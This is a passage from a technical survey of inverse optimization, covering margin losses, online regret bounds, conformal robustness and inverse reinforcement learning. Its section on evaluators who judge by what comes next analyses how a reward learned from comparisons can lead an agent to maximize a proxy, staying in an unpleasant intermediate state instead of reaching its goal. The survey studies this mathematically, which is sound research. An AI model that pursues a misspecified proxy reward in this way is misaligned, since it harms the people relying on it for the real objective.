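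The margin also reduces the influence of mistakes. The ordinary gap gave w = 1/11 for the traveller who takes the inferior road D one day in ten. With the augmented loss and a small κ, we calculate that the estimate stays at 0.2, because moving away from it now raises the loss on the nine records of B. If she took D on more than four days in ten, the all-zero objective would have the lowest loss.

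An observer with a prior guess θ̂ can replace the penalty ‖θ‖² with ‖θ − θ̂‖². The scale of the guess then matters as well as its direction. For a traveller who always takes B, guessing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gives w = 0.2, and guessing 5 and 5 gives w ≈ 0.28, even though both guesses describe the same preferences.

### Structured prediction and maximum-margin planning

Researchers in machine learning had already used the same idea for structured prediction, where the output is an object with many parts, such as a path or a matching. A structured support vector machine treats every feasible object as a class and is trained to find weights that make the observed object score better than every other by a margin. When d counts the components in which two decisions differ and the features are linear in the decision, the fit with κ‖θ‖² is the same problem as maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff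 and co-authors proposed in 2006.

Counting differences has a computational advantage. *On Correcting Inputs* (2015), which links inverse combinatorial optimization to structured prediction, explains it for matchings. During learning, the algorithm adds a penalty to the correct edges. If the model still returns the correct matching, the margin is large enough.

Continuous decisions are harder because there are infinitely many alternatives and maximizing a distance is not a convex problem. Scroccaro and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any one component, which splits the maximization into two convex problems per continuous variable. In a test with six continuous and six yes-or-no variables, the full margin took 7,060 seconds and predicted only slightly better than a margin on the yes-or-no variables alone, which took 694 seconds. For linear problems, *Maximum Optimality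 Margin* (2023), which Li and colleagues included in their Los Angeles test, puts the margin on the optimality conditions. This avoids searching an exponentially large set of candidate solutions, as a plain structured support vector machine would have to do.

Scroccaro and colleagues also tested noisy choices. Their simulated people made ten yes-or-no decisions, each optimal for a slightly different cost vector. The augmented loss led to better weights and decisions than the ordinary gap, a cutting-plane method or the decision distance. It took 241 seconds, compared with 230 for the gap and 6,192 for the decision distance.

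### The Amazon routing challenge

The largest test of the augmented loss uses the Amazon delivery routes from which Holani, Gupta and colleagues learned their grouping rules. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) assume that each driver looks for the lowest-cost tour of the delivery zones, and they learn a cost for travelling between each pair of zones.

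A route is a list of zeros and ones, one for each possible link between zones, and d counts the links on which two routes differ. For zeros and ones, this count is linear in x:

Σ |yₖ − xₖ| = Σ (1 − 2yₖ)xₖ + Σ yₖ.

To evaluate the loss, the observer adds 1 to the cost of every link the driver used, subtracts 1 from the cost of every other link, and runs an ordinary route solver. The subgradient step then lowers the costs of links that only the driver used and raises the costs of links that only the solver used. The algorithm processes the routes one at a time, in a new random order on each pass.

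The first version learned only these costs, starting from the distances between zones. It scored 0.0535 on the test routes (lower is better), which would have placed it 11th among the 48 models in the final round. Scroccaro and colleagues then examined the zone codes along the drivers' routes. They found that drivers tended to finish one group of zones before starting the next, both for areas and for larger regions, and to move between zones whose codes differ by a single step. When they added fixed penalties to the learned costs for breaking these patterns, the score fell to 0.0302, which would have placed second. With only 20% of the training routes, the score was 0.0334, which would also have placed second.

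This is a strong result on real decisions, but it provides little evidence about the margin itself. The two versions differ in their penalties and the order in which the algorithm visits the routes, so the improvement from 0.0535 to 0.0302 measures the effect of those changes. Holani and colleagues' best model, which used the ordinary gap with grouping rules, scored 0.0533 on the same test routes. The ranking is also retrospective, and some of the original contestants had already reported patterns of this kind.

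### What varied signals contribute

Each new signal has its own set of compatible weights, and the observer keeps only the weights that belong to every set. When E opens and the traveller still takes B, the upper limit for w falls from 2/7 to 1/4. Every weight below 1/4 that is compatible with the earlier choices also predicts B on the new list, so the mistake with a loss of 0.4 can no longer occur there.

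Fatemi and colleagues calculate how many varied records are enough if there is no noise. They assume that the signals are independent draws from one distribution and that the person always makes the unique best decision. The observer picks an objective that fits all N records, using a fixed rule with a unique answer, such as the smallest norm. Let d now be the number of unknown weights. The expected probability that the next decision is not among those the estimate makes optimal is then at most

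d/(N + 1).

With ten weights and 1,000 records, this is about 1%. They also show that the error is at most 2(d + log(1/β))/N with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 0.05, this bound is 2.6% in the same example.

The case of a single weight shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the lists of roads vary from day to day and the true w is 0.2. The observer starts from a guess of 0.5 and lowers it only as far as the choices require, so the estimate is the lowest upper limit from any record. A new choice can contradict the estimate only if its limit is lower than all N earlier ones. Each of the N + 1 records is equally likely to have the lowest limit, so the chance of a contradiction is at most 1/(N + 1). With d weights, at most d records determine the estimate, and the same reasoning gives a bound of d/(N + 1).

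The bound covers only whether the person's decision is among the optimal ones. The candidate −x₁ always meets that condition but leaves x₂ undetermined. Fatemi and colleagues therefore use the incenter, whose margin excludes ties on the recorded signals. They prove that the same bound applies to the probability that the estimate fails to make the person's decision the only optimal one, provided the compatible set has an interior. This condition always holds for finite lists of alternatives. The incenter had the lowest error in all their simulations, which used 5, 10 and 20 weights and up to 300 records.

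Fatemi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every learning algorithm, so no method can improve on the order d/N in general. But both bounds assume that new signals come from the same distribution as the old ones. An observer who has watched the traveller choose among the same three roads for 1,000 days can confidently predict the choice on the next such day, but neither bound applies to the day E opens.

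Observers who can choose the signals can learn much faster. A choice between two roads shows which side of their tie point w lies on, so it is informative only if that point is inside the current interval. An observer who always offers two roads that tie at the midpoint halves the interval with each answer, so ten answers would narrow it from 0.19 to 0.0002. Fatemi and colleagues leave this kind of active learning to future work, but Besbes and colleagues point out that market researchers already design questionnaires this way to learn what consumers prefer. However, the method depends on exact choices, because one careless answer would lead the observer to discard the half of the interval that contains the true weight.

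## Regret under the true objective

The weight 0.27 explained every choice the traveller had made, yet an app that used it after road E opened would cost her 0.4 per trip. This extra cost is the true regret of the learned objective:

true regret = c·x̂ − min over x in X(u) of c·x.

Here c is the true cost vector, and x̂ is the decision the forward solver returns for the learned vector ĉ. Costs in this section are linear, and x can also stand for the features of a decision, such as its time and toll. Anyone who acts on a learned objective wants low true regret, but computing it requires the true costs.

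### When the training data include the costs

In some problems the costs become known after the decision. For example, a navigation company can log how long each road took yesterday and train a model to predict tomorrow's times from the weather. Elmachtoub and Grigas study this setting in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022). Each training record pairs a signal, such as the weather, with the true cost vector. The company can therefore solve the forward problem once with the predicted costs and once with the true costs, and compute the true regret of its prediction, which Elmachtoub and Grigas call the SPO loss.

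As a function of the prediction, true regret has the same flat stretches and jumps as the decision distance. In ROUTES it is zero for w between 1/11 and 2/7, and 1.2 on either side. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore minimize a convex upper bound. If x* is the best decision under the true costs, the bound is

max over x in X(u) of [c·(x − x*) + 2ĉ·(x* − x)].

The formula is an upper bound on the true regret because, at x = x̂, its first term equals that regret and its second is twice the suboptimality gap of x*, which is never negative. It is an augmented suboptimality loss with doubled weights, in which the margin for each alternative is that alternative's true regret. In ROUTES at w = 0.5, road A gives the maximum, 1.2 + 2 × 3 = 7.2. The bound is zero for w from about 0.15 to 0.24.

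Sakaue and colleagues point out in their paper on Fenchel–Young losses that such methods need past objectives as training data, which are not available in inverse optimization. An observer who watches the traveller take B knows x* but not c. She can compute the second term of the formula but not the first, so she has to measure the misfit with the learned objective, as the suboptimality gap does.

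### Adding the gap and the true regret

The gap and the true regret compare the same two decisions under different costs. Suppose the observed decision y is optimal under c. The gap is ĉ·(y − x̂) and the true regret is c·(x̂ − y), so

gap + true regret = (ĉ − c)·(y − x̂).

The right-hand side is the learned cost minus the true cost, multiplied by the observed decision minus the predicted one. In ROUTES at w = 0.5, the learned weights on time and tolls are (0.5, 0.5) and the true ones are (0.2, 0.8), so ĉ − c = (0.3, −0.3). The traveller took B and the prediction is A, so y − x̂ = (20, 2) − (10, 6) = (10, −4). The product is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, which equals the sum of the gap, 3, and the true regret, 6.8 − 5.6 = 1.2.

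Neither the gap nor the true regret bounds the other. At w = 0.29 the gap is 0.06, but the prediction is still A and the true regret is 1.2. If the true weight were 0.28 instead of 0.2, the candidate w = 0.5 would still have a gap of 3 but a true regret of 0.08.

The identity does limit the true regret when the learned costs are close to the true ones. Since the gap is never negative, the true regret is at most the length of ĉ − c times the length of y − x̂. Rescaling ĉ does not change the predicted decision, so we can choose the scale that brings ĉ closest to c. If the angle α between the two vectors is less than 90°, the shortest distance is ‖c‖ sin α, and

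true regret ≤ ‖c‖ × ‖y − x̂‖ × sin α.

This bound is the guarantee behind the circumcenter rule of Besbes and colleagues. It holds for every feasible set, including ones the observer has never seen, but it can be loose. At w = 0.5 the angle is 31° and the bound is about 4.6, nearly four times the true regret.

### Learning as the decisions arrive

An observer who sees decisions one at a time can use the identity to limit her total true regret without ever computing it. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give the example of a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician chooses. The resident sees neither the attending's criterion nor how much worse the proposal was. In general, each round t has three steps:

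1. The learner holds an estimate ĉₜ.
2. A feasible set arrives, and the learner recommends a decision x̂ₜ that is optimal under ĉₜ.
3. The expert chooses yₜ, which is optimal under c, and the learner sees it.

The cumulative true regret R_T is the sum of c·(x̂ₜ − yₜ) over T rounds. The feasible sets need not follow any distribution, and an adversary may choose each one after seeing the learner's estimate.

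Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider proved the first bound on R_T in *Emulating the Expert* (2017). They used a method called multiplicative weights and later added a version with online gradient descent, which is easier to follow. After each decision, the learner moves from ĉₜ to ĉₜ − η(yₜ − x̂ₜ), where η is the step size, and then to the nearest allowed vector. This is the projected subgradient step for the suboptimality gap, with a single record per step. The proof follows the squared distance from the estimate to the true vector:

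1. Before the projection, the squared distance is ‖ĉₜ − c‖² − 2η(ĉₜ − c)·(yₜ − x̂ₜ) + η²‖yₜ − x̂ₜ‖². The projection cannot increase it, because the allowed set is convex and contains c.
2. By the identity, the middle term equals −2η times the sum of the gap and the true regret in that round.
3. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed cost vectors and K the largest distance between two feasible decisions. The squared distance starts at D² or less and never falls below zero, so 2η Σ(gap + true regret) ≤ D² + η²K²T.
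4. With η = D/(K√T), the sum is at most DK√T. Every gap is nonnegative, so R_T is also at most DK√T.

The proof uses the true vector c, but the update does not. The average true regret is at most DK/√T, so quadrupling the number of decisions, T, halves the bound.

In ROUTES, a step size of 0.01 moves w from 0.5 to 0.36 and then to 0.22. The first step lowers the squared distance to the true weight from 0.09 to 0.09 − 0.02 × 4.2 + 0.0001 × 14² = 0.0256. The learner recommends A on the first two days and B from then on, so the cumulative true regret, which the learner cannot compute, stays at 2.4.

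### From √T to a bound that stops growing

For general online linear problems, √T is the best possible rate. Here, though, the expert's choice gives more information than the slope of the loss. It shows that yₜ has an objective value no higher than that of x̂ₜ under the true vector, whereas the estimate ranked them the other way or tied them. In ROUTES, the traveller's choice of B after a recommendation of A rules out every w above 2/7, including the estimate of 0.5.

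Besbes and colleagues used such cuts to prove a bound proportional to d⁴ ln T, where d is the number of weights. Because √T grows faster than ln T, their bound is eventually smaller, but with ten weights, and ignoring all constants, only after about 60 billion decisions. In 2021, Gollapudi and co-authors improved the bound to d ln T by using the centroid of the remaining candidates as the estimate. They enlarge the set of candidates by a margin of 1/T, so that each mistake that adds more than about 1/T to the regret removes at least a fixed fraction of the set's volume. The volume cannot fall below that of a ball of radius 1/T, so the number of these mistakes is at most proportional to d ln T. All the other mistakes together add at most a constant to the regret.

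Both methods have to store a region with one more constraint for every mistake. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the centroid method takes on the order of d⁵T³ operations per decision, or more. They reach d ln T with an amount of work per decision that does not grow with T. Their method, the online Newton step, keeps a d × d matrix of past slopes and takes shorter steps in directions where it has already seen many. Let zₜ be the gap plus the true regret in round t. For a suitable η, the standard guarantee for this method gives

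Σ (ηzₜ − η²zₜ²) ≤ a constant × d ln T.

Every zₜ is nonnegative because the expert's decisions are optimal, so if no zₜ exceeds B, then zₜ² ≤ Bzₜ. Setting η = 1/(5B) then makes the left side at least 4/(25B) times Σzₜ, so Σzₜ, and therefore R_T, is at most proportional to Bd ln T.

Total regret that grows like ln T still has no limit as T increases. Gollapudi and co-authors also proved a bound that does not depend on T, but it is exponential in d ln d. Sakaue and colleagues, in the Fenchel–Young paper, obtained a constant bound proportional to 1/Δ² under an extra assumption. Every alternative's objective value must be worse than the best decision's by at least Δ times the distance between the two decisions.

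Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proved a constant bound for integer problems in September 2026. The feasible decisions must be whole-number vectors with bounded components, the true objective must always have a unique best decision, and the expert must always choose it. Under these conditions there is a fixed vector v that makes the expert's choice cheaper than every alternative considered, in every round, by at least some margin γ > 0. This vector need not be the true one. Putting v in place of c in the identity gives

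(ĉₜ − v)·(yₜ − x̂ₜ) = gap + v·(x̂ₜ − yₜ) ≥ γ

for every mistake. Rounds without a mistake leave the online Newton step unchanged, so after K mistakes the sum of the left sides is at most proportional to d ln K. It is also at least Kγ. Since Kγ grows faster than d ln K, the number of mistakes must be finite.

The margin can be exponentially small in d, but the regret bound depends on it only through ln(1/γ), which is then roughly proportional to d. The resulting bound is proportional to d²M ln(2M), where M is the length of the vector that lists the range of each component. The bound on the number of mistakes remains exponential in d, so the theorem allows very many mistakes as long as most of them add little regret.

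Two other papers removed the restriction to integer problems. In August 2026 Dewasurendra proved a bound proportional to d for arbitrary feasible sets, but the work per decision grows like T raised to a power proportional to d. The method also recommends decisions without estimating a cost vector. A month later, Cai and colleagues proved a bound of the same order for a method that does estimate the cost vector and needs only one forward solve and about d² other operations per decision. Like the online Newton step, their method maintains a matrix H and takes long steps in unexplored directions and short steps in familiar ones. Their proof uses H to measure the distance from the estimate to c. In each round, the squared distance falls in proportion to the regret and rises by at most a multiple of s², where s measures how unexplored the new direction is. Earlier proofs bounded the sum of the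 s² terms using the logarithm of the determinant of H, which grows like d ln T. Cai and colleagues instead use the trace of H^(−1/2), which starts at d, falls by at least a multiple of s² in each round, and cannot go below zero, so the sum has a bound that does not depend on T.

Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, reduced the order to √d in October. If the true cost vector and all decisions have length at most 1, their bound is

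R_T < 13√d for every T.

In the method of Cai and colleagues, each update to H permanently inflates the measured distance, so the updates have to be small. Gupta and colleagues cancel an update once the estimate has moved far enough from the point where they made it, which lets them make larger updates without stalling. Sakaue had reached the same order in September with a randomized method, but without a polynomial limit on its running time. AI systems found the proofs for the methods of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, and the proof checker Lean verified the second.

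No method can guarantee regret of lower order than √d. Suppose that in round i, for i from 1 to d, the learner must choose between +1 and −1 in component i, with zero in every other component. The true cost of each component is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so earlier rounds don't help the learner predict later ones. The learner is wrong half the time, and each mistake adds 2/√d to the regret, so the expected total is √d. With 100 weights, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 10 and 130, and a single mistake adds at most 2. Some papers state the lower bound as d. Cai and colleagues attribute one such case to scale, because the cost vector there has entries of 1 and −1, which makes its length √d instead of 1.

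| Method | Order of the bound on R_T | Work per decision, besides the forward solve |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and co-authors | √T | Does not grow with T |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ ln T | Grows with T |
| Gollapudi and co-authors | d ln T | Grows with T |
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | d ln T | Does not grow with T |
| Kitaoka, integer problems only | d²M ln(2M) | Does not grow with T |
| Cai and colleagues | d | Does not grow with T |
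| Gupta and colleagues | √d | Grows like ln T on average |

The last row refers to a variant that skips very small updates. It is still an open question whether a method can reach √d with work per decision that does not depend on T.

### When the expert makes mistakes

Most of these bounds assume an expert who always chooses optimally. Cai and colleagues use this assumption only to conclude that yₜ is no worse than x̂ₜ under the true objective. Their bound therefore also holds for a physician who sometimes overlooks the best treatment, as long as her choice is never worse than the resident's proposal by her own criterion. R_T then compares the proposals with her actual choices. If her choice is worse than the proposal, the learner draws the wrong conclusion about c and may move its estimate away from c.

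Let S_T be the total extra cost of the expert's own choices, compared with the best available ones and measured by the true objective. For an expert who makes arbitrary mistakes, Sakaue and colleagues (the 2025 paper on the online Newton step) limit the regret relative to her actual choices to the order of

d ln T + √(S_T d ln T).

The proof above changes because the sum zₜ can now be negative, but never by more than the expert's extra cost in that round, so zₜ² ≤ B(zₜ + 2 × extra cost). The bound on Σzₜ then has one term proportional to (d ln T)/η and another proportional to ηS_T, and choosing η to balance the two gives the square root. The learner does not know S_T, so the method runs the online Newton step with several values of η at once and combines the results.

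*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) removed the logarithm of T from the regret bound in November. For cost vectors of length at most 1, the bound is of order √d + d^(1/4)√S_T. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, as in ROUTES, the bound improves to order ln(d + 1) + √(S_T ln(d + 1)). With 1,000 weights and a perfect expert (S_T = 0), the bound falls from √1,000 ≈ 32 to ln 1,001 ≈ 7, apart from constants.

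These bounds compare the learner with a fallible expert. To compare it with the best available decisions, we have to add S_T to the bounds, and Sakaue proves that no method can avoid a term of this size. Suppose that the feasible decisions are always −1, 0 and 1, and that the expert always chooses 0. The true objective, which is to be minimized, is either x or −x, and the learner sees the same choices in both cases. The objective value of a recommendation a exceeds the minimum by 1 + a in the first case and by 1 − a in the second, which averages 1 for every a. The expected regret after T rounds is therefore at least T in at least one of the two cases. S_T is also T, so a bound of the order 1 + √S_T is impossible.

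A learner can still do as well as the expert in this example by always recommending 0. A learner can also do as well as the traveller who takes road D one day in ten. Her trips on D add an average of 0.18 a day to S_T. In the long run, the bounds guarantee that the learned weights do no worse than she does on average, but the weights could still lose an average of 0.18 a day compared with always taking B.

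### Feasible sets that never came up

R_T counts only the feasible sets that arrived while the expert was still choosing. Suppose the learner's weight w is 0.27 when road E opens. The learner recommends E, which is 0.4 worse than B under the true objective, and sees the traveller take B. With a step size of 0.01, w falls to 0.19, and the learner recommends B from then on. But if the traveller had already handed the choice over to an app, the learner would not see anyone take B, and the loss would recur on every trip.

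A bound on total regret also does not determine when the losses occur. A learner that has agreed with the expert a thousand times may have incurred very little of the regret the bound allows, and the next feasible set may be the first to expose an error.

Cai and colleagues point out that a learner can have a small R_T without identifying c. For the estimate itself, Gupta and colleagues guarantee only that it stays within about 1.46 of the true vector. This is weak, because the true vector has length at most 1, so the all-zero vector with which the method starts is already within 1 of it. The guarantee places no useful limit on the angle between the estimate and the true vector, so the bound based on sin α gives no useful guarantee on a new kind of feasible set.

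If the feasible sets are independent draws from one distribution, the learner can pick one of her T estimates at random and keep using it. Its expected true regret on a new set from the same distribution is at most the bound on the total regret R_T, divided by T. With ten weights and 1,000 decisions, the bound of Gupta and colleagues gives 13√10/1,000, or about 0.04.

### Actual and perceived quality

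So far, the true objective has been the one the expert uses. But a ride-hailing driver chooses a route by how long she thinks each road takes, and she may be wrong. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, therefore measure a recommendation in two ways. The actual optimality gap is its expected regret under the real travel times, and the perceived optimality gap is its expected regret under the times the driver has in mind. A platform wants both to be small, because a driver may ignore a good route that looks bad to her.

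Lin and colleagues show that fitting the suboptimality gap can do badly on both measures. In their example, people minimize θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ subject to x₁ + ux₂ ≥ u, with x₁ between 0 and u and x₂ between 0 and 2. For u = 10, people choose either (0, 1) or (10, 0). The true weights are equal, which makes (0, 1) best. The perceived weights are spread evenly over all directions with positive components, so about 94% of people choose (0, 1) and 6% choose (10, 0). Only the direction (1, 10) makes both decisions optimal, so once both appear in the data, it is the only one with an average gap of zero. It also makes every point on the line segment between the two decisions optimal, and a solver may return any of them.

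As u grows, the actual and perceived gaps of a randomly chosen optimum both increase without limit. Fitting the weights with the robust method of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues does not help, because the same direction still minimizes the loss.

Lin and colleagues make the recommendation robust instead. They consider every cost vector of length 1 within an angle α of the estimate, and recommend the decision whose highest cost over these vectors is lowest. They state that with enough data the actual gap in the example is then zero and the perceived gap is below π/(2√2), or about 1.11, for any α below 90°. The zero is slightly too optimistic. The robust decision is the point between (0, 1) and (u, 0) that lies nearest the origin, and its actual gap works out at (u − 1)/(√2(1 + u²)). This never exceeds 0.15, so the improvement is still large. For u = 10, direct calculation gives:

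| Recommendation | Actual gap | Perceived gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random optimum under the fitted weights | 3.18 | 2.90 |
| Robust decision | 0.06 | 0.09 |

In this example any angle works, but in larger problems the choice of α matters. Lin and colleagues choose it using held-out data. Their method borrows from conformal prediction, which builds sets that contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. They fit the estimate to one part of the records. For each record in the other part, the observer can find the smallest angle at which the set contains a cost vector that makes the recorded decision optimal. If there are 19 such records, the observer can use the largest of their angles. When the next decision comes from the same distribution, its angle is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the set contains a cost vector that makes that decision optimal with a probability of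 at least 95%.

Lin and colleagues use this coverage to bound both the actual and the perceived gap. They have to assume that the average perceived cost vector lies within a fixed distance of the true one. If every driver believes that the same bridge is slow, an analyst can infer that belief from their routes, but not the bridge's actual travel time.

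## Learning reward functions for sequential decisions

The decisions discussed so far do not affect later options. For example, the road a traveller takes today does not change which roads she can take tomorrow. When a decision does affect later options, it reflects what the person expects later as well as what she gets now. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective behind a sequence of such decisions. Its counterpart, reinforcement learning, trains a computer to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. Researchers in both fields usually maximize rewards instead of minimizing costs, so higher numbers are better in this section.

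### A sequence of decisions as one linear program

The usual model of sequential decisions is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

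In the small example MACHINE, an operator starts with a worn machine. She can run it as it is or take one step to repair it. The discount factor is ½.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | Run | Worn | r₁ = 1 |
| Worn | Repair | Good | r₂ = 0 |
| Good | Run | Good | r₃ = 3 |

If she runs the worn machine forever, she earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If she repairs it first, she earns 0 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 3. Multiplying these totals by 1 − γ gives weighted averages per step of 1 and 1.5.

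The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a there. With entries in the order of the table, running forever has the occupancy (1, 0, 0) and repairing first has (0, ½, ½). The average reward, Σ r(s, a)d(s, a), is linear in d, and so are the constraints on d. No entry can be negative, and the occupancy of each state must equal (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there plus γ times the occupancy that flows in from the step before. For the worn state, the second constraint is d(worn, run) + d(worn, repair) = ½ + ½ d(worn, run).

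Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program. Every d that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy of some policy, which takes each action in proportion to its share of the state's occupancy. Inverse reinforcement learning becomes inverse linear optimization, with the occupancy as the decision, the rewards as the objective parameters, and the dynamics determining the feasible set. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) both start from this program.

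An observer who sees the operator repair the machine can conclude that (r₂ + r₃)/2 ≥ r₁. The rewards that satisfy this condition form the feasible reward set, also called the compatible cone.

### The value a demonstrator gives up

The dual of the linear program has one variable v(s) for each state. It minimizes (1 − γ) times the expected v of the starting state, subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v of the next state) for every s and a.

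These constraints, the Bellman inequalities, require the value of each state to be at least the immediate reward from any action plus the discounted value of the next state. In MACHINE, the smallest values that satisfy them are v(worn) = 3 and v(good) = 6.

| State and action | v(s) | Reward plus discounted next value | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, run | 3 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Worn, repair | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 |
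| Good, run | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 |

By complementary slackness, an optimal policy uses only actions with zero slack. For any other policy, the constraints on d turn the suboptimality gap into a weighted sum:

gap = Σ d(s, a) × slack(s, a).

An operator who runs the worn machine forever has a gap of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the difference between 1.5 and 1. The gap is the value the demonstrator gives up under the candidate reward. The observer can fit r and v together by minimizing the total slack, which is again a linear program. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) also uses duality and complementary slackness to derive the feasible rewards for continuous states and actions.

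In practice the observer estimates d from recorded sequences, and short recordings distort the estimate. With γ = 0.95, stopping after 20 steps leaves out 36% of the total weight.

Sequential problems have another source of ambiguity besides the all-zero reward and the choice of scale. Chan and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and co-authors that adding γφ(next state) − φ(state) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function φ of the state. With φ = 2 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one, the rewards in MACHINE change from (1, 0, 3) to (1, 1, 2). Repairing still averages 1.5 and running still averages 1, so we cannot tell from the operator's behaviour whether she enjoys repairs or only their result.

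### Older methods in the same terms

Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. As Chan and colleagues describe the approach, it considers only rewards that make the observed policy optimal. Among these, it chooses the one that maximizes the sum over states of the observed action's margin over the next-best action, minus a penalty on large rewards. The approach resembles the incenter rule, except that it adds the margins instead of maximizing the smallest one, so a large margin in one state can make up for a tie in another. Later versions handle larger problems by building a list of candidate policies, much like the cutting-plane method for whole-number decisions.

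Apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004, looks for the policy that minimizes the largest shortfall against the demonstrator over a class of rewards, rather than choosing a single reward. Since copying the demonstrator gives a shortfall of zero, the resulting policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's under every reward in the class. This guarantee covers the true reward only if the class contains it. The method is also conservative, so if the class contains both (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), an apprentice of the operator who never repairs will not repair either.

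Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that, when the dynamics are deterministic, people choose whole sequences of actions by the softmax rule. Its negative log-likelihood is therefore a Fenchel–Young loss, which is smallest when observed and predicted frequencies match. Matching them is not always enough to recover a reward. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves that matching occupancies need not make the error in the Bellman equation zero at every state and action, because matching constrains only an average, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. In the linear program, errors cannot cancel because the Bellman inequalities keep every slack nonnegative.

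Chatbot developers often learn reward functions from comparisons instead of demonstrations. An evaluator sees two sequences and picks one. In the standard model, the probability of picking the first is σ(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the sequences' total rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the evaluator picks the first, the loss is −log σ(R₁ − R₂), which is the softmax loss with two options, and the suboptimality gap is max(0, R₂ − R₁).

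### When evaluators judge by what comes next

The comparison model assumes that people add up the rewards within each sequence and ignore what happens afterwards. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study evaluators who also count the value of the state where a sequence ends. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, minimizing the standard loss on unlimited data recovers each state's value up to a constant, rather than its reward. The learned reward still predicts every choice probability correctly.

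They construct a problem with three states to show how much harm this can do. A common state has reward 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε, taking the agent to an instrumental state with reward −1. There the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has reward M and returns the agent to the common state. With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. By our calculation, the learned rewards for the three states are 0, 16.8 and 18.9. Under these rewards, staying in the instrumental state earns 16.8 per step and cycling earns 2.1. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays in the instrumental state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

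Even a partial confusion of reward and value can lead to this policy. If the learned reward is a mixture of the two, we calculate that a weight of about 13% on value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight, however small, is enough when M is sufficiently large and ε sufficiently small. The example requires a valuable state that the agent can rarely visit and an unpleasant stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely, and the theorems cover only this example. The example still rules out any general guarantee that a low comparison loss means low true regret, because the loss here is as low as it can be.

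### Demonstrations and comparisons as linear constraints

Kim, Zhang and colleagues do not assume a probability model of choice. They work offline from a fixed set of recordings, so they must estimate both the dynamics and the demonstrator's occupancy. Errors in the estimated dynamics can make even the demonstrator's policy look infeasible. They therefore allow small violations of the flow constraints and a small suboptimality gap, and keep every reward that satisfies the resulting linear conditions. From these, they pick the reward that maximizes the difference in average reward between the demonstrator and a deliberately poor policy, such as random actions. This excludes rewards that give both policies the same average, including the all-zero reward, as long as some candidate gives the demonstrator a higher one.

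They prove that, with high probability, the demonstrator is nearly optimal under every reward in the estimated set, compared with policies that visit each state and action at most B times as often as the demonstrator does, for a chosen B ≥ 1. One part of the error shrinks like √(|S||A|/N), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and N is the number of recordings. The rest comes from the allowed gap and from short recordings, which add a term (1 + B)γ^H for recordings of length H. In their experiments, γ = 0.95 and H = 20, so this term is at least 0.72 on a reward scale from −1 to 1, and more recordings do not reduce it.

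Each comparison adds one linear constraint, which lets the rejected sequence earn more reward than the chosen one by at most a set tolerance. Kim, Zhang and colleagues state that a reward satisfying all n constraints will, with probability at least 1 − δ, violate a new one at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) of the time. This bound holds for a reward fixed in advance, but it can fail for a reward fitted to the comparisons. For example, suppose that no two comparisons share any states and that the observer requires the chosen sequence to win by a positive margin. A reward can then satisfy all n constraints and be zero in every other state, so it violates every new constraint.

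In 200 simulations per sample size, with ten states and two actions, the linear programs generally came closer to the true optimal occupancy than maximum-likelihood methods did. Adding comparisons between sequences to the demonstrations improved the results, and ratings of how much better one sequence was improved them more than simple choices did. But the simulated evaluators always chose the sequence with the higher reward, while the competing method assumed that they followed a softmax model. The experiment therefore measures robustness to a wrong choice model, and a test with softmax evaluators might have given different results.

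### Demonstrators who all make mistakes

Junca and Leiva combine the gap with a prior guess r̂. Converted to rewards, they minimize

α‖r − r̂‖² + gap(r),

where α sets the weight of the guess. Suppose the operator in MACHINE never repairs and the guess is the true reward, (1, 0, 3). For any α up to 1.5, we calculate that the fit moves r to about (1.33, −0.17, 2.83), where her behaviour is just optimal. At α = 3 it moves only half as far and leaves a gap of 0.25, in effect treating half of the original gap as her mistake. Her behaviour alone cannot show which α is right. The prior also has a computational price. In their bound, the number of steps grows with |S|³|A|² when α is positive, but only slightly faster than |S||A| when α is zero.

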